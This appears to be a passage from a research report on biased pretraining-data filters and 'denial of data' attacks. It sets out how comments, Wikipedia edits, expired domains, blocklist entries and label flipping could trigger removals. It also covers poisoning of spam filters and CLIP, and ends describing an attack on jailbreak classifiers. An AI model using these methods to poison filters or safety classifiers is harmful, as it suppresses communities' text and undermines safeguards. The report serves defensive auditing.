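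The 37% loss is therefore for a mix of genuine AAE and wrongly flagged documents, and the rate for genuine AAE could be quite different. If 42% of the flagged documents were genuine AAE before the word list ran, and the list removed the wrongly flagged ones at the corpus average of 7.6%, it must have removed about 78% of the genuine ones to produce the 37% loss. If it instead removed half of the wrongly flagged ones, which is plausible for pages full of explicit song titles, the rate for genuine AAE would be about 20%.

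The same judges found AAE more often among the flagged documents that the word list had removed than among those it had kept. If that holds generally, the list removed genuine AAE at a higher rate than the flagged group as a whole, and the labelling errors make the bias look smaller than it is. The evidence is thin, since only a quarter of the judged texts had been removed and all had a probability of at least 0.5.

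A separate classifier that detects 17 grammatical constructions of AAE gave a similar result. All 17 were less frequent after filtering with the word list. The most common construction before filtering was the omission of "to be", as in "he at home". It declined considerably relative to the others, so the word list may also have changed which kind of AAE remained.

A retention rate doesn't measure the quality of the surviving text. Of the surviving C4 texts that contained AAE features, the judges thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and others came from company accounts and forum posters imitating the dialect. About 12% of the AAE documents in the filtered corpus shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. If a curator loosened a filter and the AAE count rose, the gain could be mostly text like this.

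### Newer filters

C4 dates from 2019, and newer pipelines also use classifiers. Deas and colleagues therefore ran 16 more recent filters for language, toxicity and quality on text from RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered pool of Common Crawl pages. They took all texts with an AAE probability of at least 0.8 and an equal number that the dialect model rated just as likely to be White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans and common on Wikipedia. They put every filter's scores on a common scale, where a higher score meant the filter was more likely to keep the text. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including language and toxicity filters, gave the AAE texts a lower average score than the White Mainstream English texts.

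Deas and colleagues reasonably conclude that most filters are more likely to remove AAE, but they compared average scores rather than removals. A difference in averages leads to few extra removals if both groups score far from the threshold and to many if they score close to it. The AAE texts were also about a third shorter than the others (510 against 785 on average), and some quality filters favour long texts. In C4, judges had found AAE features in fewer than a third of the documents given a probability of 0.8 or more of being AAE, so the AAE sample from RedPajama-v2 may also have contained many lists of rap artists.

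In a second test the researchers used collections whose origin they knew: transcripts of AAE speakers in conversation, AAE tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. Conversation transcripts are rare on the web, however. The test had no matching White Mainstream English collections, so it shows how the filters rank kinds of AAE but not whether they treat the dialect fairly.

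AAE's share of the documents also varied widely between corpora, from 0.18% in RedPajama-v2 to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Stricter filtering probably explains some of this difference, but the corpora also draw on different sources and years, so comparing their shares doesn't show what fraction of AAE documents a filter kept.

### Where the bias in toxicity scores comes from

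In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced the bias to the human labels that toxicity classifiers learn from. They studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which paid online workers had sorted into categories such as "offensive", "abusive" and "none". The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more often workers had labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

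The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive White-aligned ones. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of White-aligned tweets as abusive. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that workers had considered toxic or spam, but only 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

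Accuracy did not reveal any of this. On the smaller collection, the classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the AAE tweets and only 87.5% of the White-aligned ones. Accuracy depends on the mix of labels, and when workers have labeled most AAE tweets offensive, a classifier that does the same will usually agree with them. A corpus builder who checked accuracy by dialect would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE.

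Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they assume AAE tweets are not really more offensive on average, and that testing this would take a deep knowledge of the social norms around swearing. Their labelling experiment avoids part of the problem by having separate groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets under different instructions. With no extra information, workers said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the task named the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked workers to think about the author's likely race. Because the tweets were the same, at least some of the "offensive" labels came from workers who did not recognise the dialect. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would exaggerate the effect.

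These experiments used tweets, whereas pretraining filters score web pages. Dolma's fastText classifier was also trained on the Jigsaw dataset, which Sap and colleagues did not examine. They did find similar bias in Perspective, which gave two short AAE phrases toxicity scores of 90% or more and their general American English equivalents 7% or less. AAE speakers do not consider either phrase toxic. Deas and colleagues later included Dolma's toxicity classifier among the filters they tested, which makes it more likely that the problem carries over to pretraining.

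### Whose writing a quality filter prefers

Quality filters learn from reference texts instead of labels for offence, so the choice of reference texts affects what they remove. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter, which OpenAI had described but not made public. Their version distinguished Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary Common Crawl text with 91.7% accuracy.

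They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit an audit because they belong to one genre and each has a known location, which the team matched with census data. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher, though each effect was small after the team controlled for the others. A school in a county with 14 percentage points more urban residents scored about one point higher on average, and so did one in a neighbourhood where homes cost twice as much. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

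Subject matter had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sports scored 25 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, while using first- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 5. The pronoun effect suggests that a patient's own account of living with asthma would score lower than an impersonal article with the same facts, though the size of the difference may well vary outside school newspapers.

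The scores also agreed poorly with other measures of quality. The filter did not separate news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable from those they rate as unreliable. For 12,100 essays from an English-language test, the examiners' marks barely correlated with the filter's scores (0.12). The essay question made a large difference, with essays about advertising scoring far higher than essays about travelling in groups, which tend to include personal stories. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

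These results make it harder to use retention rates as a test for tampering. The rates for two subjects can differ widely simply because people write about one in a newspaper's style and about the other in the first person. If a reviewer finds that asthma pages survive less often than diabetes pages, the gap is little evidence of tampering unless the two sets of pages have a similar mix of genres and lengths.

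### Counting the people whom filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier examined how filtering varies with the people a text mentions, rather than the dialect it is written in. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl and looked for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted these people by gender and by whether their origin was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

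| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
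| Quality classifier, pages popular on Reddit as reference | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers consistently remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Their figures support this for C4's list, fastText and profanity-check, which remove mentions of Western women at roughly two to four times the rate for Western men. Perspective removes too few mentions to support a conclusion, about 29 of Western women (0.13%) and about 6 of post-colonial women (0.11%). The quality classifiers remove mentions of men more often, so auditing only the toxicity step would give a misleading picture of the whole pipeline.

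Some of the removal was presumably intended. Among the Western women whom the toxicity filters and word lists removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations of Western women before filtering. The method covers only people notable enough for Wikidata, and it applied the word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences. C4's rule, which removes whole pages, would have removed more mentions.

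Developers seldom run audits like these on their own data. In their survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to limit the harm that filtering does to minorities. They name Dolma as the notable exception; its builders checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

### Why a biased filter might be easier to exploit

No one in these studies was trying to get anything removed, so the disparities are not evidence of an attack. They may still matter to an attacker, because a page that a filter already scores badly is closer to the removal threshold. This is an inference that none of the studies tested.

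In the earlier example, which averaged scores by length, a 40-word comment raised a 1,000-word article from 0.05 to about 0.08, far below the threshold of 0.5. If the filter had already given another article of that length 0.49, the new score would be

(1,000 × 0.49 + 40 × 0.95) / 1,040 ≈ 0.508

and the filter would remove it. The comment moves the second article by less than the first, by about 0.02 instead of 0.035, but that is enough. In general, for an article of *n* words, a comment of *m* words with score *c*, and a threshold *t*, the comment causes a removal when the article's own score is at most *t* but above

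*t* − (*m*/*n*)(*c* − *t*)

In the example this is 0.5 − 0.04 × 0.45 = 0.482, so the comment could remove only articles that already score between 0.482 and 0.5. For a 100-word article the lower limit falls to 0.32. Short pages are therefore more exposed. The AAE texts from RedPajama-v2 were about a third shorter than the White Mainstream English texts, which would make their range of vulnerable scores about one and a half times as wide.

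A dialect's exposure depends on how many of its pages fall in that band, which can't be worked out from its removal rate. Two groups could each lose half their pages at a threshold of 0.5 and still differ in exposure. If one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1.8% of its pages lie in the band, compared with 4.5% for a group whose scores are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. A classifier that scores nearly every page close to 0 or 1 would put almost no pages in the band, however biased it was. The studies report removal rates and average scores but not the number of pages just below a threshold, which a corpus builder could count from saved scores.

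The margin argument also depends on the kind of rule. C4's word list, the source of the best-documented disparity, has no margin, because a single match removes a page. Surviving AAE pages contain no listed words, like surviving pages in any other dialect, so the list's bias towards removing AAE pages doesn't make the survivors easier to remove. Under a rule that limits the proportion of flagged words, some AAE pages probably do start closer to the limit, because word lists include terms that are ordinary in the dialect. The argument fits toxicity classifiers best, though the evidence for it there comes mostly from tweets. It applies to quality classifiers in reverse, since an attacker would have to lower a page's score.

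Bias could help an attacker in another way, even under C4's rule, because it leaves fewer documents to remove. The word list left 280,604 documents that the dialect model labelled as AAE. If the list had removed such documents at the corpus average of 7.6%, about 413,000 would have remained. An attacker who wanted to halve what was left would have to remove about 140,000 documents instead of 207,000. Both numbers are large for someone who has to reach each page separately, but the same arithmetic applies to a dialect or subject with only a few thousand surviving pages.

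## Checking who can add text or labels that trigger a removal

A page that scores just below a threshold is at risk only if someone can change what the filter reads or how it judges the page. Anyone can comment on an open blog, but few outsiders can change a classifier's training labels. Researchers have measured how often strangers' comments would reach a corpus, but the evidence for the other routes comes from experiments with different aims or is conjecture.

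### Commenting on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often text that a stranger adds to web pages would end up in a training corpus. Their hypothetical attacker uses the web like any member of the public. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's code, data or model, but can post comments automatically. HALFLIFE multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

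*P*(included) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured) × *P*(not filtered)

A page is injectable if a stranger can add text to it. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for traces of comment systems and found them on 3.4%. A comment is captured if it survives text extraction, as 71.9% of the inserted comments did. Finally, 5.5% of the pages with captured comments passed Dolma 3's hand-written rules, English check and quality thresholds. A deduplication step made no difference. The product is

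0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of crawled pages, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The team tested posting on their own installation of WordPress, the blogging software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, and posted nothing on real websites. With default settings, WordPress accepted comments without an account, and the comments appeared in the extracted text. Real sites may block automated posting in ways that archived pages don't show, so the 3.4% figure may be too high.

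A table in the paper's appendix suggests how much too high that figure is. Of 372,883 pages with comment systems, 84,429 (23%) had forms that accept comments without an account. But 372,883 is more than twice the 181,857 pages in the sample, so the two counts must come from different scans, and combining them gives only a rough estimate.

Advertisements also put third-party text on a page, but they didn't prove a workable way to add it to training data. Among about 1.06 million ad slots in archived pages, the team found no text ads, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills later. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most ads appeared inside separate frames whose text a crawler can't read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

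### How many pages comments could remove

Graf and her co-authors studied how often added text gets into a training corpus. They did not test denial of data, and "denial of service" in their paper means a poisoned model that gives garbled answers. Their results are still relevant here because an attacker can only cause the removal of pages that would otherwise have been kept. The relevant figure is the 7.2% survival rate for pages with their original comments.

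| | Getting a comment into the corpus | Getting a page out of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comments that survive extraction | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Pages that pass the filters | 5.5%, with inserted comments | 7.2%, with original comments |
| Product, per million crawled pages | About 1,340 | About 1,760 |

The 1,760 pages per million is a rough ceiling for one route and one pipeline. To reach it, an attacker would have to comment on every eligible page and succeed every time. If an attacker could comment on only the 23% of pages with open forms, the ceiling would be about 400 per million.

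The success rate is unknown, but there are reasons to expect it to be low in this pipeline. The team ran no toxicity filter, so an abusive comment could count against a page only indirectly. The comments in the study also made no significant difference to survival, even after a language model revised them over several rounds using feedback on which had survived.

A page is removed if it breaks any one rule, so a comment written to make it fail might well have more effect.

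An attacker would also waste most of the comments. Only 5.2% of pages with comments (0.719 × 0.072) would both carry the comment into the extracted text and otherwise survive filtering, so removing one page would take about 19 comments, even if every extracted comment triggered the filter. Someone who first ran the published filters could skip pages where a comment would have no effect, so this protects a secret pipeline better than an open one. Moderation may offer more protection, because a comment abusive enough to trip a toxicity filter is also the kind that site owners delete, and it has to stay up until the crawler arrives.

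### The ceiling as a share of the corpus

Most crawled pages never reach the corpus, so the possible loss is a larger share of the corpus than 1,760 per million. By the counts in *Olmo 3*, 15.3% of documents passed the hand-written rules and the English check. About a third of the web documents left after deduplication contributed to the training mixture. If the same fraction held before deduplication, the pipeline would keep about 5% of crawled pages, or 50,000 per million. The 1,760 pages would then be about 3.5% of those kept.

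That third reflects the team's choice of topics as well as quality, so the true share may be lower. Measured against the 15.3% alone, the ceiling would be 1.1%. A simpler estimate assumes that pages with comments survive as often as other pages, so the survival rate cancels out and the share is 0.034 × 0.719, or about 2.4%. All three estimates put the reachable part of the corpus at a few percent.

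The count per million depends much more on the pipeline. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of online conflict over generative AI, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses through reconstructions of three pipelines. The FineWeb pipeline kept 8.7%, C4's kept 15.3% and DCLM's kept 0.2%. C4 would therefore have far more pages with comments to lose than DCLM, although the share of the corpus at risk could be similar.

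Who can trigger a removal also depends on how the rule counts words. *Essential-Web v1.0* describes a rule that rejects a page with more than ten words from a list of obscene terms, unless a classifier rates the page as likely mathematics or code. The rule ignores page length, so obscene words in a comment count as much under a long article as under a short one, and words from several commenters add up. A heated thread could exceed the limit without an attacker. But the pipeline discards most documents by the end of this stage, so it would have discarded many of these pages anyway.

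### Why some subjects are more exposed

A few percent is an average over the whole web. An estimate for a single subject should replace the 3.4% with the share of that subject's own pages that accept comments. If *q* is that share among the pages that would survive, comments could reach at most about 0.72*q* of them.

Suppose a corpus would keep 1,000 pages of clinical guidance on asthma, mostly from hospitals and government agencies, and 5% of them have comment sections. At most 36 pages are exposed. If the corpus would also keep 1,000 accounts by patients, mostly from blogs and forums, and 80% of them accept comments, the limit is about 575. The percentages are invented, but the difference is probably real for any subject that people discuss mainly on blogs and forums. A forum page consists entirely of posts by members of the public, so there is no separate article to keep if the posts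 are discarded.

Small subjects are also vulnerable because there is less text to remove. Graf's team makes a similar point about languages with little text online, where a given number of planted comments makes up a larger share of the text. The risk to developers of non-English models may therefore be higher than the English figures.

### Editing open sites before a snapshot

Comments reach a corpus only by chance, but Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its content on a schedule, and many developers train on them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) studies an attack called frontrunning, in which a vandal changes an article shortly before it is copied. The published copy keeps the change even if an editor soon reverses it.

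At the time of the study, copying of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day and followed a fixed order. The researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the copying would reach a given article. About a third of the reversals in Wikipedia's edit history came more than an hour after the edit. From this they estimated that malicious edits could have entered the copies of 6.5% of English articles. The estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep an attacker well below these rates.

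That research concerned inserting text, so applying it to getting content removed is an inference. If a builder filtered Wikipedia with C4's word list, one listed word in the copy would remove the article. The Dolma 3 team applied only a minimum-length rule to Wikipedia, so flagged words would have no effect there, but an article that a vandal had emptied just before copying would fail the rule. The loss could last because developers reuse old copies.

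The researchers suggest holding each copy for a day and applying the reversals trusted editors make during that time. On the English Wikipedia, this would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with about 50% for a five-minute window.

### Buying expired domains

Some datasets, especially of images, are published as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the files from those addresses. If a domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different files from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues found that less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets they studied. On the day COYO-700M came out, less than $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The team bought some expired domains and over six months recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. They looked for signs of such tampering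 and found none.

For a text corpus, buying a domain achieves little by itself. Common Crawl stores copies of pages, so a new owner can't change what is already archived. Later crawls miss the old pages once the original site goes offline, whether or not anyone buys the domain.

A defence against this attack can cause false removals. Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers add a cryptographic hash for each file, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all, and that users discard files that don't match. They tried this on a dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although the team had found no sign of tampering in that dataset. With this check, whoever controls an address can also get its content discarded by changing the file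 at all.

### Getting a site onto a blocklist

A single change has the largest effect when it is made to an address blocklist. The pipeline in *FLUX* removes a page if its address matches any category of the UT1 list, so a gambling entry has the same effect as an adult one. In the paper's sample, this rule removed 12,057 documents and 0.26% of the tokens.

The manual check for RefinedWeb showed that blocklists contain wrong entries, but it is conjecture that someone could deliberately get a harmless site listed. The risk would depend on how the list's maintainer checks new entries and how quickly they remove wrong ones.

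A correct blocklist entry can also cause false removals when a domain changes hands. Suppose a patients' charity lets its domain expire, a gambling company buys it, and the blocklist rightly adds it. A corpus builder who applies the current list to a crawl from five years earlier would discard the charity's old articles on asthma. This is plausible because Carlini and colleagues observed that attackers routinely buy expired domains, and they found that 0.24% of RefinedWeb's data came from expired domains. The loss can happen by accident, though an attacker could in principle cause it deliberately. A builder can avoid it by using a version of the list from about the same date as the crawl.

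FLUX also applies three rules to the words in a page's address, which together removed about 3,300 documents in the same sample. One rejects a page if a listed string occurs anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word. On sites that build addresses from titles, the person who starts a forum thread therefore chooses some of the words the rule checks. Later commenters usually can't change the address.

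### Supplying examples or labels to a classifier

An outsider might instead influence the data a classifier learns from. Carlini and colleagues ran the closest experiment, on images, using CLIP, a type of model that learns to place an image near its caption in a shared numerical space. A filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion compares an image's position in that space with the positions of several sexual concepts and rejects the image if it is too close.

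The researchers chose ten harmless images. For each one, they found 1,000 captions that the dataset marked as unsafe and whose images were on expired domains that were for sale. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced those images with the harmless one. A CLIP model trained on the altered dataset of about 400 million pairs learned to associate the harmless images with unsafe text. The filter then wrongly flagged 90% of the harmless images. Each target required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

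This experiment shows that outsiders could cause false removals without changing a filter's rules or threshold, but not that they could make a filter reject a whole subject. The attack targeted particular images, and every poisoned example contained an exact copy of one. Text about asthma varies from page to page, so an attacker would have to teach the classifier something much more general.

The way builders train text quality filters also limits this route. DCLM and Dolma 3 used ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. If a builder picked a million of these at random from the 252.6 billion documents Dolma 3 started with, each page would have about a 1 in 250,000 chance of being picked, so an outsider would need about 250 million crawled pages to get 1,000 into the sample. The examples of good text are easier to influence, since some come from a public Reddit forum, but adding text there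 would teach the classifier to favour similar pages.

Toxicity classifiers learn from human labels, and paid online workers, who are in a sense outsiders, labeled the collections that Sap and colleagues studied. A group of dishonest workers could mark harmless posts about a community as abusive. Abbas and colleagues note that such label flipping requires direct access to the labels. The known precedent in text filtering is an attack in which Nelson and colleagues corrupted the spam filter SpamBayes, and nobody appears to have repeated it on a filter for pretraining data. If someone did, the damage could spread widely because many builders reuse the same published classifiers and label collections.

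### Strings and tags that ask for exclusion

Some text is added to mark content for exclusion. The makers of a test for AI systems can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in its files so that developers can find copies and leave them out of training. A site's owner can also list pages that crawlers should avoid in a file called robots.txt, or add a "noai" tag to a page's code.

Only someone who controls a site can normally edit its robots.txt file or page code, but a stranger could paste a canary string into a comment because it is plain text. If a pipeline dropped every page that contained the string, the rule would work like C4's word list. It is uncertain whether any large pipeline does this. The filtering stages that Graf's team ran include no such check, and using canary strings against other people's pages remains conjecture.

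The effect of site owners openly blocking crawlers is much better documented. Zhang and colleagues cite a study which found that more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully off limits to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, over a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block such crawlers. This loss happens before filtering, so a reviewer won't see it in the retention rate.

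A study by Zhang and colleagues offers little evidence that authors also try to trip the filters, for example by adding profanity to their own work. Of the 931,640 posts they collected from 25 Reddit communities that discuss AI, 3,312 described an action against AI systems. Image cloaking, which alters pictures to interfere with training, was the most common action against training data. Only 4.6% of the posts concerned data poisoning, and four mentioned the noai tag. None of the study's categories covers profanity or canary strings.

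The lack of such a category means little, because the researchers found most posts by searching for the names of known tools. They estimate that the search caught 9% of the posts about opting out of training and 2% of those in the "other" category. Authors may be adding profanity or exclusion strings, but there is no documented case.

An author who controls a whole page could make it fail the filters. Zhang's team generated pages of meaningless text in a clean format, and 91.9% passed the FineWeb filters. Removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut that to 16.4%, and cut the C4 pass rate from 49.2% to 7.4%. Other changes that removed nearly every page from FineWeb made no difference to the C4 pass rate, so an author couldn't rely on one change to keep a page out of every corpus. A commenter has less control because a comment doesn't change the article's formatting.

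### Withholding data from inside

People who collect or select the data can leave content out without triggering a filter. Abbas and colleagues describe this as "training data reduction", but their only example of it is hypothetical. Their experiments test a different attack, in which a small number of toxic examples written in African American English affect how a model responds to that dialect.

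An insider could also set a stricter cutoff for one topic or add a few words to the filter's word list, and the change could pass as ordinary tuning. This is conjecture, since there is no public case of a developer's employee doing this to suppress a subject.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse methods for controlling AI systems, notes that only well-resourced actors with access to the whole training process can feasibly suppress information by filtering their own pretraining data. It adds that filtering or manipulating public data can affect other developers' models without their knowledge. The maintainer of a popular open corpus, blocklist or classifier may therefore have more influence than an employee of one company.

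### Whether anyone has shown the whole attack

There appears to be no published demonstration of denial of data against a pretraining corpus. A full demonstration would have to show that an outsider caused a filter to drop pages it would otherwise have kept, that the dropped pages covered a large part of a subject, and that a model trained on the remaining text performed worse on that subject.

HALFLIFE covers how an outsider's text is delivered but not how the page is removed. The CLIP experiment covers false flags, though on images chosen one by one. Abbas and colleagues describe what a model would lose but do not measure it. These results come from different systems, so multiplying their success rates would not give a meaningful probability for the whole attack.

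Nobody has reported an attack in the wild, but this is also weak evidence that none has happened, because outsiders can rarely inspect the discarded pages. Researchers could test the first step of an attack fairly easily without touching a live website. Graf's team has released code that puts replacement comments into archived pages and runs the pages through the filters. Someone could add a toxicity filter and count the pages that pass with their original comments but fail with abusive ones. The 1,760 figure assumes that every comment succeeds, and this test would replace that assumption with a measured rate.

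## Comparing with attacks that made other filters block legitimate content

Since 2006, researchers have made a spam filter, a network defence and several chatbot safeguards reject legitimate content. In each experiment, the attacker either changed what the filter learned or added text to the material it judged. An outsider would have the same two options for attacking a corpus, corrupting a classifier's training data or seeding comments, so these experiments help judge how likely each is to work.

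### Teaching a spam filter the wrong words

SpamBayes, the filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked, learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It gives each word *w* a score:

*P(w)* = *L* × *S(w)* / (*L* × *S(w)* + *S* × *L(w)*)

Here *S* and *L* are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and *S(w)* and *L(w)* are the numbers of each that contain the word. A word scores 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail and 1 if it occurs only in spam.

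Suppose an organisation trains the filter on 2,500 spam and 2,500 legitimate messages, and the word "inhaler" occurs in 10 legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. An attacker then sends 300 spam messages containing the word, and the organisation retrains the filter with them. The number of spam messages rises to 2,800, and the new score is

2,500 × 300 / (2,500 × 300 + 2,800 × 10) ≈ 0.96

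The same 300 messages would raise a common word's score much less, to only about 0.35 for a word that occurred in 500 of the legitimate messages and no spam. The vocabulary of a narrow subject is the easiest to corrupt because it is rare in general mail. Ten attack messages would be enough to bring "inhaler" to the neutral score of 0.5.

SpamBayes pulls the score of a word it has rarely seen towards a preset value, but this adjustment is tiny once the word has appeared in 300 messages. It judges a new message by combining the scores of at most 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" label on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a spam label.

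These attacks on spam filters assume that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its header, and that the victim always labels the attacker's messages as spam. Those labels are correct, so a check for labelling errors would find nothing wrong. Similarly, if the abusive posts in a toxicity classifier's training data often mention a particular community, correct labels would still raise the scores of the words used about that community. This can happen without an attacker, because people who harass a group usually name it.

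The team first tried an indiscriminate attack, in which each attack message contained tens of thousands of words. The filter's original training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. After 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Each of these messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of posts on Usenet, an early system of online forums. The attacker therefore supplied far more than 1% of the text. The team counted 6.4 times as many tokens in 204 such messages as in the whole original dataset, so 101 messages would hold about three times as many as the dataset.

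The *focused* attack, which tries to block one particular legitimate message, is closer to denial of data. The team randomly picked 20 legitimate emails as targets for a filter trained on a 5,000-message inbox. For each target, they added 300 attack messages containing words that the attacker had guessed from it. Guessing 30% of a target's words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the training set, but 300 of 5,000 is 6%, so it is safer to rely on the count.) With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. With only 20 targets, the 60% could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

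An attacker trying to block a subject would find the guessing easier than this, since anyone can list words typical of pages about asthma. But the SpamBayes percentages can't be applied directly to a corpus filter, because SpamBayes counts words and scores each one separately, while fastText learns its word representations and decision rule together. Nobody knows whether the same proportion of attack text would shift a fastText toxicity classifier as far.

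### Two defences, and the attack that got past them

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence they called *Reject On Negative Impact*, which checks how each message affects the filter before adding it to the training data. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trains the filter with and without the new message, and compares the errors. The defender repeats this five times and rejects the message if it clearly made the filter worse.

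This defense worked perfectly against the indiscriminate attack in a small experiment. Training on any one attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8 out of about 25. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple cutoff separated the two groups. The tiny training sets helped, because one enormous message has a lot of influence when there are only 20 others.

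The defence could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. Focused attacks target a message that has not yet arrived, so the damage may not be visible in the mail the defender already has. Similarly, a corpus builder who vetted new training examples by their effect on a general test set would miss examples that made a toxicity classifier reject only asthma pages, unless the test set contained such pages.

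The second defence set the thresholds from the data. An attack that raises the scores of all messages leaves their order roughly intact, so the defender can train the filter on half of the messages, score the other half, and choose thresholds that separate spam from legitimate mail. With these thresholds, the filter no longer marked any legitimate message as spam and labelled only a moderate number "unsure". But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox.

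Dolma 3's quality step already resembles this defence, because it ranks pages within a topic and keeps the share its builders want. If a corrupted classifier lowered the score of every health page by the same amount, about as many health pages would survive as before. But if it lowered only the scores of asthma pages, they would fall to the bottom of the health ranking and other health pages would replace them.

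### Blocking rules that a machine writes

Network operators have used automatic signature generators to stop worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers. A generator identifies suspicious-looking traffic and writes a rule, or signature, that blocks anything similar. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make such a system block normal traffic.

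The researchers ran their main test on Autograph, which generates blocking rules automatically. The attacking machines first acted like a worm scanning for victims, so Autograph marked them as suspicious, and then they sent copies or pieces of ordinary requests for a web page. Autograph generated a rule against what the suspicious traffic had in common, which would have blocked everyone else's requests for that page. The researchers targeted three pages with two attacking machines. At every workable setting, at least eight of ten attempts produced one or more blocking rules, even though the researchers had exempted fragments of the normal requests from blocking. They ran the attack on recorded traffic, so Autograph did not have to pick it out from the background noise of a live network.

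In a second paper, from 2007, Chung and Mok argued that testing each new rule against a sample of normal traffic, and dropping any rule that would block it, does not solve the problem. They devised two advanced attacks that this check cannot stop, as long as normal traffic has certain common characteristics. It was already clear from their first paper that a rule could pass the check and later block new pages, because the sample contains only traffic that already exists.

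A check on a sample of good text would have a similar weakness in a corpus pipeline. A new blocklist entry or word rule could pass the check and still remove text in a rare dialect or on a recent subject, because the sample would contain little of either.

Corpus pipelines give an outsider less opportunity to manipulate filtering than Autograph did. People wrote C4's word list, and nobody can add to it by posting comments. The closest equivalent is an address blocklist such as UT1, which gets some entries from automated searches. An outsider might influence those searches, but Chung and Mok's experiment is only loose evidence for this because it involved a different kind of system with different criteria.

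### A classifier that learned to reject a whole subject

In their image experiment, Carlini and colleagues made a filter reject ten particular pictures. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a text classifier reject most harmless questions about a chosen subject.

They attacked Rapid Response, a method for keeping jailbreak classifiers up to date. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a chatbot past its safety rules, and the classifier blocks prompts it classifies as jailbreaks. When a new jailbreak gets through, a language model writes variants of it, and the developer retrains the classifier on them. According to the paper, Anthropic uses the method in its safeguards. The team attacked their own reconstruction, which used Meta's open classifier Llama Guard 4 and Google's Gemini models to write the variants.

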